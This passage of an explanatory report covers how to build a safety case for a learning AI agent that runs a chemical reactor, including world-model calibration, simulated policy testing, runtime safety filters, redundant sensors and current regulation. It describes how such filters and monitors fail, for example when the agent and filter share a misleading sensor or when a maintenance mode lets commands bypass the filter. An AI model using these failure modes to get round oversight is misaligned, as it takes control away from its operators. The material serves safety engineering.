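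The data came from two collections of real robot recordings. Bridge shows a WidowX arm in 24 environments, and DROID shows a different arm from three cameras in a wider range of scenes. All three versions of the probe had low calibration errors on 110 Bridge test recordings. The adjustable version, trained and tested on DROID, had an expected calibration error of 0.073 and a maximum calibration error of 0.174 on 83 test recordings.

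To test outside the training data, the researchers ran a real WidowX arm in a toy kitchen. They changed the background, lighting, clutter, target object or look of the gripper, and recorded ten runs for each kind of change. Over these 50 runs, the ECE was 0.100 and the maximum 0.171. The probe stayed fairly well calibrated even though the videos got visibly worse. However, most of the changes affected only how the scene looked, and the researchers chose gripper attachments that would not noticeably alter the arm's movement. T2's enlarged batches, by contrast, involved a change in behaviour that the readings might not have shown.

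The probe is also better at giving the right average confidence than at finding individual errors. On Bridge, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for the fixed threshold and −0.17 for the adjustable one, where −1 would be perfect. In the version that sorted errors into ranges, the correlation was positive, so higher confidence went with larger errors. Mei and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of large errors to learn from, a problem that a model of rare accidents would share. As a substitute for an ensemble that requires less computation, they also generated several videos with one model and measured how much the videos differed. This measure's correlation with error was 0.42, slightly stronger than the probe's −0.36 in the same comparison, but it takes several times the computation. The signs differ because one measures uncertainty and the other confidence.

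For a reactor, engineers could define accuracy by what matters for safety, for example by requiring the predicted peak temperature to be within 3°C of the true peak. A predicted image that is mostly correct is of little use if it shows the pressure gauge's needle in the wrong position.

### Ranking robot policies in simulated worlds

An owner may also want to know how well an agent will perform overall before it touches the real equipment. Engineers can let the agent act inside a world model, which generates what the agent would see after each action, and count how often it succeeds.

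In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind checked a simulator's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials in total. The simulator was a version of the company's Veo video model trained further on robot data. They compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded.

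The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. It also ranked the effects of unfamiliar conditions on the best policy. Extra objects on the table did the least harm, a new background did more, and a new object to pick up did the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates in these conditions was 0.86.

Safety can't depend on world models underestimating success. Xu and colleagues found some that have the opposite bias and rate most failing actions as likely successes. A model that predicts too many failed tasks can also still predict too few dangerous ones. Choromanski and colleagues report that their simulator still models contact between objects poorly, and that objects sometimes appear from nowhere.

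The simulator may be more useful for finding hazards than for counting them. The researchers edited dangerous items into the starting images and let the policy act. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors lying on the keyboard. Both behaviours recurred when the team recreated the scenes with real props. Such a discovery is useful even if the simulator's success rates are wrong, because a real test can confirm it. Finding no hazards in the simulator is much weaker evidence about the policy's safety.

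Studies published in 2026 report closer agreement between simulated and real results. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran eight policies through 4,186 simulated trials, and the results correlated at 0.989 with a public leaderboard based on real trials. Tu and colleagues tested six policies in 90 sessions each and fed the recorded actions into their world model. The predicted success rates correlated at 0.983 with the real ones.

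Neither figure shows that the predictions are calibrated. Suppose a simulator underestimates every agent's risk tenfold:

| Agent | True runaway rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| C | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| D | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2,500 |

The ranking is perfect and the correlation is exactly 1, because correlation measures only how closely the points follow a straight line. But agent A's actual risk is five times the owner's limit, even though its predicted risk is half that limit.

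The correlations are also uncertain because there are so few policies. By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.983 across six policies has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.85 to 0.998.

Some scoring choices that improve a ranking also make the scores harder to use as probabilities. Jeon and colleagues used a language model that can interpret video to rate each run's progress from 0 to 5, giving credit for what the robot achieved before the simulation went wrong. When they scored only success or failure, the rank correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922. But a score of 3 out of 5 can't be compared with an observed frequency, and an agent running a reactor should get no credit for a good yield before a runaway. The team also edited images to place the robot in extreme settings, including a nuclear facility and a mine tunnel. Scores in those settings had a correlation of 0.970 with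 the ordinary leaderboard, but no real robot ran there, so this shows only that the policies kept roughly the same order.

Averages over many runs can also hide mistakes about individual ones. *WorldLine* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated videos could show if a particular series of actions would succeed. Its model was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% to 73% for rival models. It still helped robots choose actions. When a policy proposed 32 series of actions and the robot carried out the one whose simulated result looked best, success in a separate physics simulator rose from 59% to 78% for one policy and from 41% to 62% for another. An owner could use such a model to improve yield among actions already known to be safe, but should not use it to decide which actions are safe, because it is wrong in about one run in four.

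### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

If a simulator is wrong by a consistent amount, engineers can measure the error and correct for it. They run a small number of real trials, simulate the same conditions, and add the average difference to the result of a much larger simulation. This method is called prediction-powered inference:

corrected estimate = simulated mean + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

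Suppose the reactor agent crosses 140°C in 3% of 10,000 simulated batches. The owner then runs 200 real batches under close supervision and simulates each with the same recipe, material and starting conditions. The temperature crosses the limit in 12 of the real batches (6%) and 7 of the simulated ones (3.5%). The simulator is too low by 2.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is

3% + 2.5% = 5.5%

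The corrected estimate is more precise when the simulator predicts crossings in the same batches where they really occur. If six batches crossed the limit in both, the 95% margin is about 2.6 percentage points. The 200 real batches alone would give an estimate of 6% with a margin of 3.3 points, and the owner would need about 320 real batches to reach 2.6. But if only three batches crossed in both, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one from the real batches alone, even if the simulator had the right overall crossing rate.

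Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the method on a robot arm that picked up and placed about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 paired trials at a time and confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, the correlation between paired results was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated trials narrowed the average 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. For a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

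When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the general policy succeeded more often and the correlation fell to about −0.05. The simulator then gave no benefit, because it could not predict the small differences that remained. Running more simulations does not solve this. Even in the successful cases, the benefit levelled off as simulations were added, because the 60 real trials limit how precisely anyone can estimate the simulator's error.

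The savings are therefore likely to be smallest for rare events such as runaways, where a safety case most depends on them. If the true runaway rate is 1 in 10,000 batches, there is a 99.4% chance that 60 real batches will contain none. If the paired simulations contain none either, the measured gap is zero and the corrected estimate is the same as the simulator's. Yet 60 batches without a runaway cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a real rate of almost 5%. The method is better suited to common events, such as temperature crossings. The real trials must also be a random sample of the conditions in which the agent will work.

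### Forecasts that could support a safety case

An owner who uses a forecast in a safety case should test the decision it supports. Suppose the agent may cut the coolant only when the model puts the chance of crossing 140°C below 1%. The owner needs to know how often the temperature crosses that limit after cuts made under this rule. If there are no crossings in 600 batches with such cuts, the 95% upper bound on the crossing rate is about 1 in 200, whatever the model's expected calibration error. This supports the claim about crossings, and the emergency cooling system has to provide the rest of the safety margin.

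The owner should fix the event, the model version and the pass mark before the test begins. The test should use cuts chosen by the agent's planner, with an operator and the emergency cooling ready. The owner needs a separate result for each condition they want to permit, such as warm coolant, a scaled jacket or a new supplier, because a good average can hide a bad result in one of them. A model that fails with warm coolant could still qualify for use with cold coolant.

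Two kinds of uncertainty remain after the predictions pass such a test, and calibration cannot remove either. The first is chance. When a perfectly calibrated forecast gives a 1% risk, the temperature still crosses the limit in one batch out of a hundred on average. The owner can reduce this uncertainty only by changing the process or measuring something new, such as the reactivity of each shipment.

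The second is a hazard that has never appeared in the data. T2's reactor exploded on its 175th batch. A model that predicted zero chance of an explosion for every batch would have had zero calibration error and a perfect Brier score over the first 174, and an ensemble trained on the same records would probably have made the same prediction.

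## Using predictions to restrict actions

A rule such as "cut the coolant only when the forecast risk is below 1%" protects the reactor only if something enforces it. A safety filter between the agent and the coolant valve enforces the rule by accepting, changing or rejecting each action before it takes effect.

The simplified reactor can show how a filter works once its equation includes stronger cooling. If x is the number of degrees above 120°C, then five minutes later

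xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + u

where u is the effect of the coolant setting. It is 0 at the normal flow, +1 after a cut of one tenth, and −3 with the valve fully open. The limit is still 140°C. Suppose the mixture is at 130°C and the agent proposes cutting the coolant by a tenth.

### From proposal to valve

The filter first checks the age of the reading. If the 130°C reading is ten minutes old and the coolant was already low, the mixture may have reached 136.6°C by now. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. It needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a quarter-second delay and a small margin. If something blocks its view and it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the filter should reject the movement, however confident the agent is.

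The filter then checks that the batch is within the operating conditions. A batch that is a third larger than permitted fails this check regardless of the forecast, because nobody has tested the forecasts for batches that large.

Next comes the forecast itself. Five world models each estimate the chance that the temperature will cross 140°C if the agent makes the cut and the valve then opens fully. Four of them give 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.2%, but the fifth gives 1.9%. The average of 0.5% is within the 1% limit. A cautious filter adds a penalty for disagreement:

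cautious risk = average + k × standard deviation

With k = 2, the cautious risk is 0.5% + 2 × 0.7% = 1.9%, and the cut fails. The owner has to choose k by testing on held-out batches.

The filter selects the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed. It keeps the normal flow if the cautious risk estimate for doing so is 0.5%. If no moderate setting passes, it opens the valve fully. If even that looks doubtful, it starts the emergency cooling and calls the mentor.

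The disagreement penalty can also go into the agent's planning, as a deduction from the predicted reward:

score = predicted reward − λ × model uncertainty

This makes the planner less likely to choose a schedule just because the model has underestimated its risk. But a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a simulated robot with such a penalty to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The robot still failed in 63% of trials, and in 95% when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. A filter with a hard limit on uncertainty reduced these rates to 26% and 36%, though the robot then left 33% and 23% of the trials unfinished.

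### Keeping a way back

A simpler filter might block an action only if the next temperature would exceed 140°C. At 130°C, it allows the cut because the mixture will reach only 133°C. Five minutes later it allows the same setting again, and the temperature rises to 136.6°C. The next step would reach 140.9°C, so the filter blocks that setting and opens the valve fully. The temperature still keeps climbing and crosses the limit 35 minutes later.

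The filter acted too late because the point of no return is 135°C, not 140°C. At 135°C, the reaction's extra heat adds 3°C per step, exactly as much as the fully open valve removes. Above 135°C, the temperature keeps rising even with the valve fully open.

Reachability analysis is a method for finding such points. Engineers define a margin ℓ(s), which is positive when situation s is acceptable and negative once the failure has happened. For the reactor, ℓ is 140°C minus the temperature. They then solve for a value V that takes the future into account:

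V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the situation that follows action a. The formula takes the smaller of the present margin and the best margin the system can still preserve. If V is negative, no series of actions can prevent the failure. A filter based on V allows any action that leads to a situation with a positive V, and otherwise substitutes the action that keeps V highest.

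*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates the difference between ℓ and V with a simulation in which a robot reached for a green block between two red ones and knocked the red ones over. The value function V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while ℓ, a classifier trained to recognise failure, detected it only at step 28, when they were down.

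Reachability can also account for disturbances, such as a shipment that reacts more strongly than usual, by assuming the worst one within a stated bound. If a disturbance can raise the temperature by up to 0.5°C per step, the reactor's point of no return falls to 132.5°C. The proposed cut at 130°C could then lead to 133.5°C, so the filter rejects it. Keeping the normal flow leads to 132.5°C at worst, which is just acceptable.

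These figures depend on how well the cooling works. If mineral scale in the jacket reduces the effect of a fully open valve from 3°C to 2°C per step, the point of no return drops to 130°C even without a disturbance. A filter that still used the old figure would allow actions from which the reactor could not recover.

Li (2026) notes in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the value function V requires much more computation as the number of variables grows. A grid with 100 values per variable has 100 points for temperature alone, but 100 million for four variables. Filters that work from camera images therefore learn an approximate V from simulated experience in a world model. This makes the method usable on robots but removes the mathematical guarantee, since the world model, the failure classifier and V may all contain errors.

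### Barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe region. Let h(s) be the distance to that edge. In continuous time, the filter accepts only actions that satisfy

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is a function that is zero at the edge and grows with distance from it. The system may approach quickly from far away, but must slow down as it gets close.

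For the reactor, h = 15 − x, since the edge is at 135°C. Suppose the filter lets each five-minute step use up at most a fifth of the remaining distance. A little algebra turns this into a limit on the coolant setting:

u ≤ 3 − 0.4x

At 125°C, u can be at most +1, so the agent can cut the coolant by a tenth. At 130°C, u can be at most −1, so the filter changes the proposed cut into a moderate increase. It requires a fully open valve only at 135°C. It therefore intervenes earlier and more gently than the reachability filter.

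The method works only if the engineers put the edge in the right place. If they set it at 140°C, the same rule would demand more cooling than the valve can supply whenever the temperature exceeded 137.5°C. Li points out that valid barrier functions are hard to design for complicated machines. A barrier function also cannot verify the state estimate it receives, according to Or. One remedy is to apply the rule to every state consistent with the readings. If the thermometer may read 2°C too low, the filter should treat a reading of 130°C as 132°C.

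### A backup controller

The owner can avoid much of this mathematics by installing a simple backup controller, such as one that opens the coolant valve fully. Like the cautious policy in SOOPER, the backup takes over before any action after which it might be unable to rescue the reactor. Engineers can analyse and test a controller with one fixed response much more thoroughly than a neural network.

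*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a related method called model-predictive shielding. A world model simulates the agent's next H steps, and the backup plan replaces them if the predicted chance of failure at any step reaches a threshold. H has to be long enough for the danger to appear in the simulation. With H = 1, the method would be the same as the filter that let the reactor reach 136.6°C.

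*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that stopping as a backup can itself be hazardous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. A chemical reactor can't simply be switched off either, because full cooling slows the reaction but leaves raw material in the vessel, which can react later if the cooling fails. The backup must therefore include a way to finish the batch or dispose of it safely.

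| Method | What it assumes about the dynamics | What it assumes about the state estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for uncertain forecasts | The models disagree where their predictions are wrong | The readings contain whatever affects the risk |
| Reachability | The model is accurate, or its errors stay within a known bound | The state is known, or the filter checks every state it could be |
| Barrier function | Engineers know how each action changes the distance to the edge, and the controls are strong enough to stay inside | As for reachability |
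| Backup controller | The backup works from every state in a tested region | The readings show whether the system is still in that region |

### Permitted actions that add up

A limit of 1% per decision is much looser than it looks. An eight-hour batch contains 96 five-minute decisions. If the agent used its full allowance each time, the temperature would cross 140°C in

1 − 0.99⁹⁶ ≈ 62%

of batches. To keep crossings to 1 batch in 50, each decision could add a risk of only about 1 in 4,800. A better arrangement gives the whole batch one allowance and subtracts the risk of each decision as the agent uses it. The agent can then take a somewhat larger risk early on, but it has to be more careful afterwards.

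Harm can also accumulate through other people's reactions, and a filter that checks only one vehicle or vessel will miss it. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that merges assertively without touching anyone but sets off a chain of braking behind it. Repeated waiting can also leave a car in a deadlock. At a plant with several reactors, each filter might correctly open its own valve on a hot afternoon, and together they could exhaust the shared coolant supply. The owner therefore needs a limit for the whole site as well as for each vessel.

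### Filters on real robots

Nakamura and colleagues tested their learned filter on a robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which sweets spilled, then trained the filter inside that model, which caused no more real spills. A deliberately poor controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a good controller, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

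It also worked with bags of other colours, but failed to prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which were stiffer. The model apparently treated the M&M's bags as similar to familiar ones, but had not learned how they moved. A reactor model could fail in the same way if a new supplier's raw material gave normal readings at first and then reacted faster.

Seo and colleagues designed their filter for such unfamiliar cases. It treats high model uncertainty as a failure in its own right, by replacing the margin ℓ with

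min{ ℓ, κ(ε − uncertainty) }

where ε is the highest uncertainty allowed and κ is a positive scaling factor. The filter therefore steers away from situations the model does not understand, before it reaches them. Uncertainty here is the disagreement among five predictors, after subtracting the randomness that each predictor expects.

One test of the new filter used a robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower. The test replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with a filter that ignored uncertainty, compared with 8% with the new filter. Only the filter changed between the two sets of replays, but all of them used nearly the same tower.

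The researchers set ε by conformal prediction on 30 recordings. This guarantees a limit on how often the filter mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones. A safety case needs a limit on how often the filter misses a real danger, which this method does not provide.

Disagreement also fails as a warning when all the predictors make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, showed this with a simulated car that entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors continued to agree with one another until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each forecast with what the sensors then report. If recent forecasts have been wrong by up to q, it assumes the worst situation within q of the next forecast:

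cautious V = lowest V within distance q of the forecast

If the reactor's recent forecasts had been off by 2°C, the filter would treat a forecast of 133°C as 135°C. The car's filter detected the larger forecast errors as soon as the car began to slide, and steered it away from the obstacle.

Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They made 480 runs, replaying both good and bad throws. When they fed the world model camera images that were ten frames (about two thirds of a second) old, their filter rescued twice as many bad throws as the best rival. But their filter learns from its errors, so it has to make some first and would give little protection against a single sudden change. They also offer no formal guarantee of safety.

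None of these filters is reliable enough to protect a reactor. Even the lowest safety integrity level allows at most 1 failure in 10 emergencies. The Jenga filter failed in 4 of 50, so its true failure rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. The Skittles filter failed in 4 of 15, which puts the same bound at about 50%. An owner could use a learned filter to reduce how often emergency cooling is needed, but should not count it as a substitute.

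### When the filter repeats the agent's mistake

Suppose the agent proposes a dangerous action in 1 batch out of 100 and the filter misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through in 1 batch out of 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of the agent's dangerous proposals come from a stuck thermometer that also misleads the filter. The rate becomes

0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1 in 920

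which is eleven times worse, even though 90% of the agent's errors have nothing to do with the thermometer.

The main objection to safety filters that rely on the agent's own sensors is that whatever misleads the agent can also mislead the filter. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* describes a pallet that blocks the one camera both systems use, so the safety layer confirms the agent's mistaken view. Kim and colleagues produced this effect with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It failed in 17 of 20 trials with only an ordinary camera, but succeeded every time with an infrared camera as well.

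They also measured how much each camera reduced uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot. The ordinary image removed about 22% of it and the infrared image 80%. The gap in classification accuracy was much smaller, 87% against 97%, because much of that accuracy comes from recognising the common, safe case. An owner could measure this reduction in uncertainty for the plant's sensors before building a filter that relies on them.

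Even with good sensors, a filter can miss a hazard if it relies on the planner's compressed summary of their readings. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared filters that missed the same share of hazards. A filter with its own summary, trained for safety, blocked about half as many safe actions as one that used the planner's summary. Separate training may therefore reduce needless stops as well as mistakes the filter shares with the planner.

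A flawed filter can still be useful. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) tested a filter in simulation with battery terminal positions that were wrong by twice the filter's safety margin. The filter still cut the hazard rate from 26.9% to 9.4%, while task success fell from 44.3% to 37.5%. The objection therefore shows only that the owner needs evidence that the two failures are independent before multiplying their rates together.

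### Independent protection and its price

The most direct response is to give the filter different sensors. Li built filters that used a camera, a laser scanner or both for a walking robot, which had the fewest collisions with both. For the reactor, a pressure gauge or a calculation of how much heat the coolant carries away could check the thermometer's reading. The extra devices must be separate in practice; *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions that redundant parts may share software, calibration, communication links or a power supply.

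More sensors can also mean more false alarms. Suppose each thermometer misses a dangerous temperature in 1% of cases, gives a false alarm in 1% of batches, and fails independently of the others:

| Arrangement | Missed dangers | Batches with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One thermometer | 1% | 1% |
| Two, either of which can open the valve | 0.01% | about 2% |
| Three, of which two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

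The third thermometer slightly reduces protection but makes interruptions far less frequent. None of the arrangements helps if all the thermometers are in the same cool corner of the vessel.

Physical limits do not depend on a forecast. A mechanical stop can prevent the coolant valve from closing beyond a minimum flow, and a smaller batch releases less heat. These limits work even if the agent, the filter and the world model are all wrong about the reaction in the same way, provided the engineers who chose the limits did not make the same mistake. But the limits apply to every batch, so when the reaction is mild, the owner uses more coolant or makes less product than safety requires.

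The remaining option is to stop whenever there is doubt. In one set of Seo and colleagues' simulated trials, their filter cut failures from 44% to 15% but raised unfinished trials from 4% to 28%. Successes rose only from 52% to 57%, so most of the prevented failures became unfinished tasks. In Cao and Bansal's simulations, the same filter stalled a robot arm by repeatedly classifying ordinary situations as unfamiliar. They argue that an unfinished task is less bad than a failure because the robot can try again.

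If the filter wrongly opens the valve in 1 of every 1,000 decisions, it will interrupt about 9% of batches, or 14 a year at T2's busiest pace. Each interruption wastes material, since a spoiled batch cannot be rerun, and leaves operators with a vessel of partly reacted chemicals to deal with. It also puts pressure on the owner to raise the limit. A better sensor or a smaller operating range also costs money, but either can reduce false alarms without letting dangerous actions through more often.

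## Writing a safety case for a system that changes

A tested world model, a safety filter and an emergency cooling system each lower the risk of a runaway, but none alone shows that the reactor is safe enough. The safety case has to combine the evidence about all three into one argument that a reviewer can check. The argument starts from a top claim, which rests on narrower sub-claims, each of which rests on further sub-claims or on evidence such as a test result.

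### The reactor's case in outline

The top claim is that the reactor has fewer than 1 runaway in 10,000 batches while the agent controls the coolant. It holds only within the reactor's operating conditions, such as the permitted recipe and batch size, and only for a named version of the agent.

Engineers then look for everything that could make the claim false. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of HAZOP, a method for working out what might happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. At the reactor, a late temperature reading could hide a rise, a wrong batch weight could let an oversized batch through, and without a coolant supply no valve setting would help. Safeguards can also create hazards, so engineers have to consider what would happen if emergency cooling started needlessly.

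A runaway can happen in two ways. The temperature may cross 140°C and the emergency cooling may then fail, or the reaction may run away without setting off the emergency cooling at all:

risk = crossing rate × cooling failure rate + risk of an undetected runaway

With the earlier limits of 1 crossing in 50 batches and 1 cooling failure in 200 crossings, the first term uses up the whole allowance. If the owner halves the crossing rate to 1 in 100, the first term falls to 1 in 20,000, which leaves 1 in 20,000 for undetected runaways. Testing whether undetected runaways are that rare would take about 60,000 clean batches, so the owner has to support the figure from the chemistry and the equipment, for example with a pressure switch that starts the emergency cooling even if the thermometer is wrong.

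| Sub-claim | Evidence | A fact that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list covers every reaction the mixture can undergo | Calorimeter tests taken far above the working temperature | Another reaction begins just above the highest temperature tested |
| The plant refuses any batch outside the operating conditions | Attempts to start oversized batches and batches with faulty sensors | The weighing scale has drifted, so an oversized batch looks normal |
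| When the agent acts on the model's forecasts, fewer than 1 batch in 100 crosses 140°C | 300 supervised batches without a crossing | All 300 used one supplier's raw material |
| No command reaches the valve without passing the filter | Inspection of the wiring and code, and attempts to get round the filter | A maintenance mode connects the agent directly to the valve |
| The emergency cooling fails in fewer than 1 crossing in 200 | 600 successful trials with warm coolant and a scaled jacket | The trials started at 125°C instead of 140°C |
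| An operator responds to a call for help within five minutes | Unannounced drills on every shift | At night, one operator watches two reactors |
| The owner notices a worsening agent and suspends it in time | Old logs replayed with faults added | The fault grows too slowly to set off an alarm |

The filter's row contains no failure rate, because any good a learned filter does appears in a lower crossing rate.

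Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to be indefeasible, meaning that no new fact would overturn its conclusion. A reviewer tries to think of such a fact for every step, including the steps that join the rows. Suppose a tenth of all crossings happen because the coolant supply has failed, and the emergency system draws on the same supply. Both rows could have passed their tests, but the emergency cooling would still fail in at least a tenth of crossings, so the risk would be at least 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. The owner could fix this by giving the emergency system its own tank. If no one can repair a defeated step, the owner has to narrow the operating conditions or weaken the top claim.

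### Three ways to approve an agent that learns

The evidence in the table describes the version of the agent that the engineers tested. A reviewer of a fixed system approves that version and reviews it again when someone modifies it, but if the agent keeps learning, the reviewer has to decide whether to approve versions that do not exist yet.

The simplest option is to freeze the agent so that nothing in it changes after approval. An agent with fixed weights and a growing log of batches is only partly frozen. The evidence for a frozen agent stays relevant as long as the plant and its materials stay the same. But scale builds up in the cooling jacket, and a frozen agent cannot adapt to it. The owner must also be able to keep the agent frozen. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many applications depend on another company's model, which that company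 may update outside the owner's control.

Another option is to approve each change. A copy of the agent learns from the plant's records while the approved version runs the reactor, and the owner submits the copy for review when it seems better. If every new version needed its own 300 supervised batches, one review would take nearly two years at T2's busiest pace. But much of the case can carry over. New weights do not affect the calorimeter tests or the emergency cooling trials, so the reviewer can concentrate on the crossing rate and on whether the monitoring still works. Keeping the learned parts separate from everything else makes each later review much smaller.

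The third option is to approve a plan for limited changes in advance. The reviewer agrees which parts may change and how far, which tests each new version must pass, and what happens if a version fails. For the reactor, the plan might allow monthly updates to the agent's weights, require the coolant flow to stay between 90 and 110 litres per minute, and forbid any change to the filter or the emergency cooling.

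Nobody can run 300 new batches every month, so such a plan works only if the evidence covers every version the plan permits. If engineers have shown that the reactor stays safe whatever the agent does between 90 and 110 litres per minute, the agent can learn new schedules within that range to improve the yield, with little effect on safety. Without that evidence, the plan allows untested versions into operation at each scheduled update.

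Repeated testing can also defeat a plan. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe version 5% of the time, and the owner submits 20 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each. It should also compare every version with the original standard. If the plan only limited each version to 10% more risk than the last, ten updates could multiply the risk by about 2.6.

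### What regulators and standards allow in late 2026

Aviation comes closest to requiring a freeze. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance that covers only models "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes reinforcement learning. EASA also said it would at first keep machine learning out of components that need the two highest levels of assurance, where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. As of August 2025, a draft standard that SAE International was developing with its European counterpart accepted only supervised learning (training on labelled examples) that ends before the system enters service, expressly to prevent learning in operation (SAE International, 2025).

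These limits are starting to change. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that work with no person present, and took comments until 12 August. EASA could accept reinforcement learning without accepting learning in flight, because an agent can learn by trial and error in a simulator and have its weights fixed before approval.

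If the reactor produced a drug ingredient, a draft annex to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for medicines would matter more. Under the draft, as quoted by the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), models that keep learning during use "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In its comments, ISPE objected to this exclusion and asked regulators to set out what they expect of learning models instead. ISPE's own guide recommends testing the learning process as well as the model, and setting clear triggers for stopping it.

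The clearest example of a bounded plan comes from US medical device regulation. Since December 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan for AI software include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. They may be automatic and may differ from one site to another. If the same approach were applied to twenty reactors, each agent could adapt to its own cooling jacket, but the plan would have to include evidence that the tests work for all twenty.

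The EU AI Act contains a similar provision for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include certain safety components. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Article 15 also requires providers to address feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The reactor agent could create one by avoiding a coolant setting, since its logs would then contain no data on whether the setting was safe. The Act's obligations take effect in phases, and its provision on planned changes does not replace industry-specific safety rules.

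UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification for AI in road vehicles, cover what the argument should contain, but neither gives a company permission to operate. UL 4600 requires a safety case but sets no maximum accident rate, and it calls for the developer to update the case as the product changes. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim may be failing. In their example, a car should stay one metre away from pedestrians, and repeated breaches reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. For the reactor, an indicator could be the share of batches that peak above 130°C. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements existing vehicle safety standards and calls for an assurance argument about the AI system and measures to keep it safe during operation.

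The most relevant text for a chemical plant is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, and to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI. They also state that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. They do accept learning, and recommend updating models with new plant data and validating them in simulation before deployment. This fits the option of approving each change much better than an agent that alters itself during a batch.

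CISA also asks owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events, which is a good test of the sub-claim about operators. Suppose an alarm goes off for 90% of the batches that are on course to cross the limit and 5% of the others. If 1 batch in 100 is on course to cross it, 1,000 batches produce about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones. Operators who find that five out of six alarms are false may stop responding quickly, and a drill they know about would not reveal this.

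### Trust in the guard or in the learner

Engineers disagree about how much of a safety case can rest on the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for what they call the dependability perspective, in which engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components they can understand and check. They contrast it with a trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers seek assurance about the AI itself through careful training, testing and analysis.

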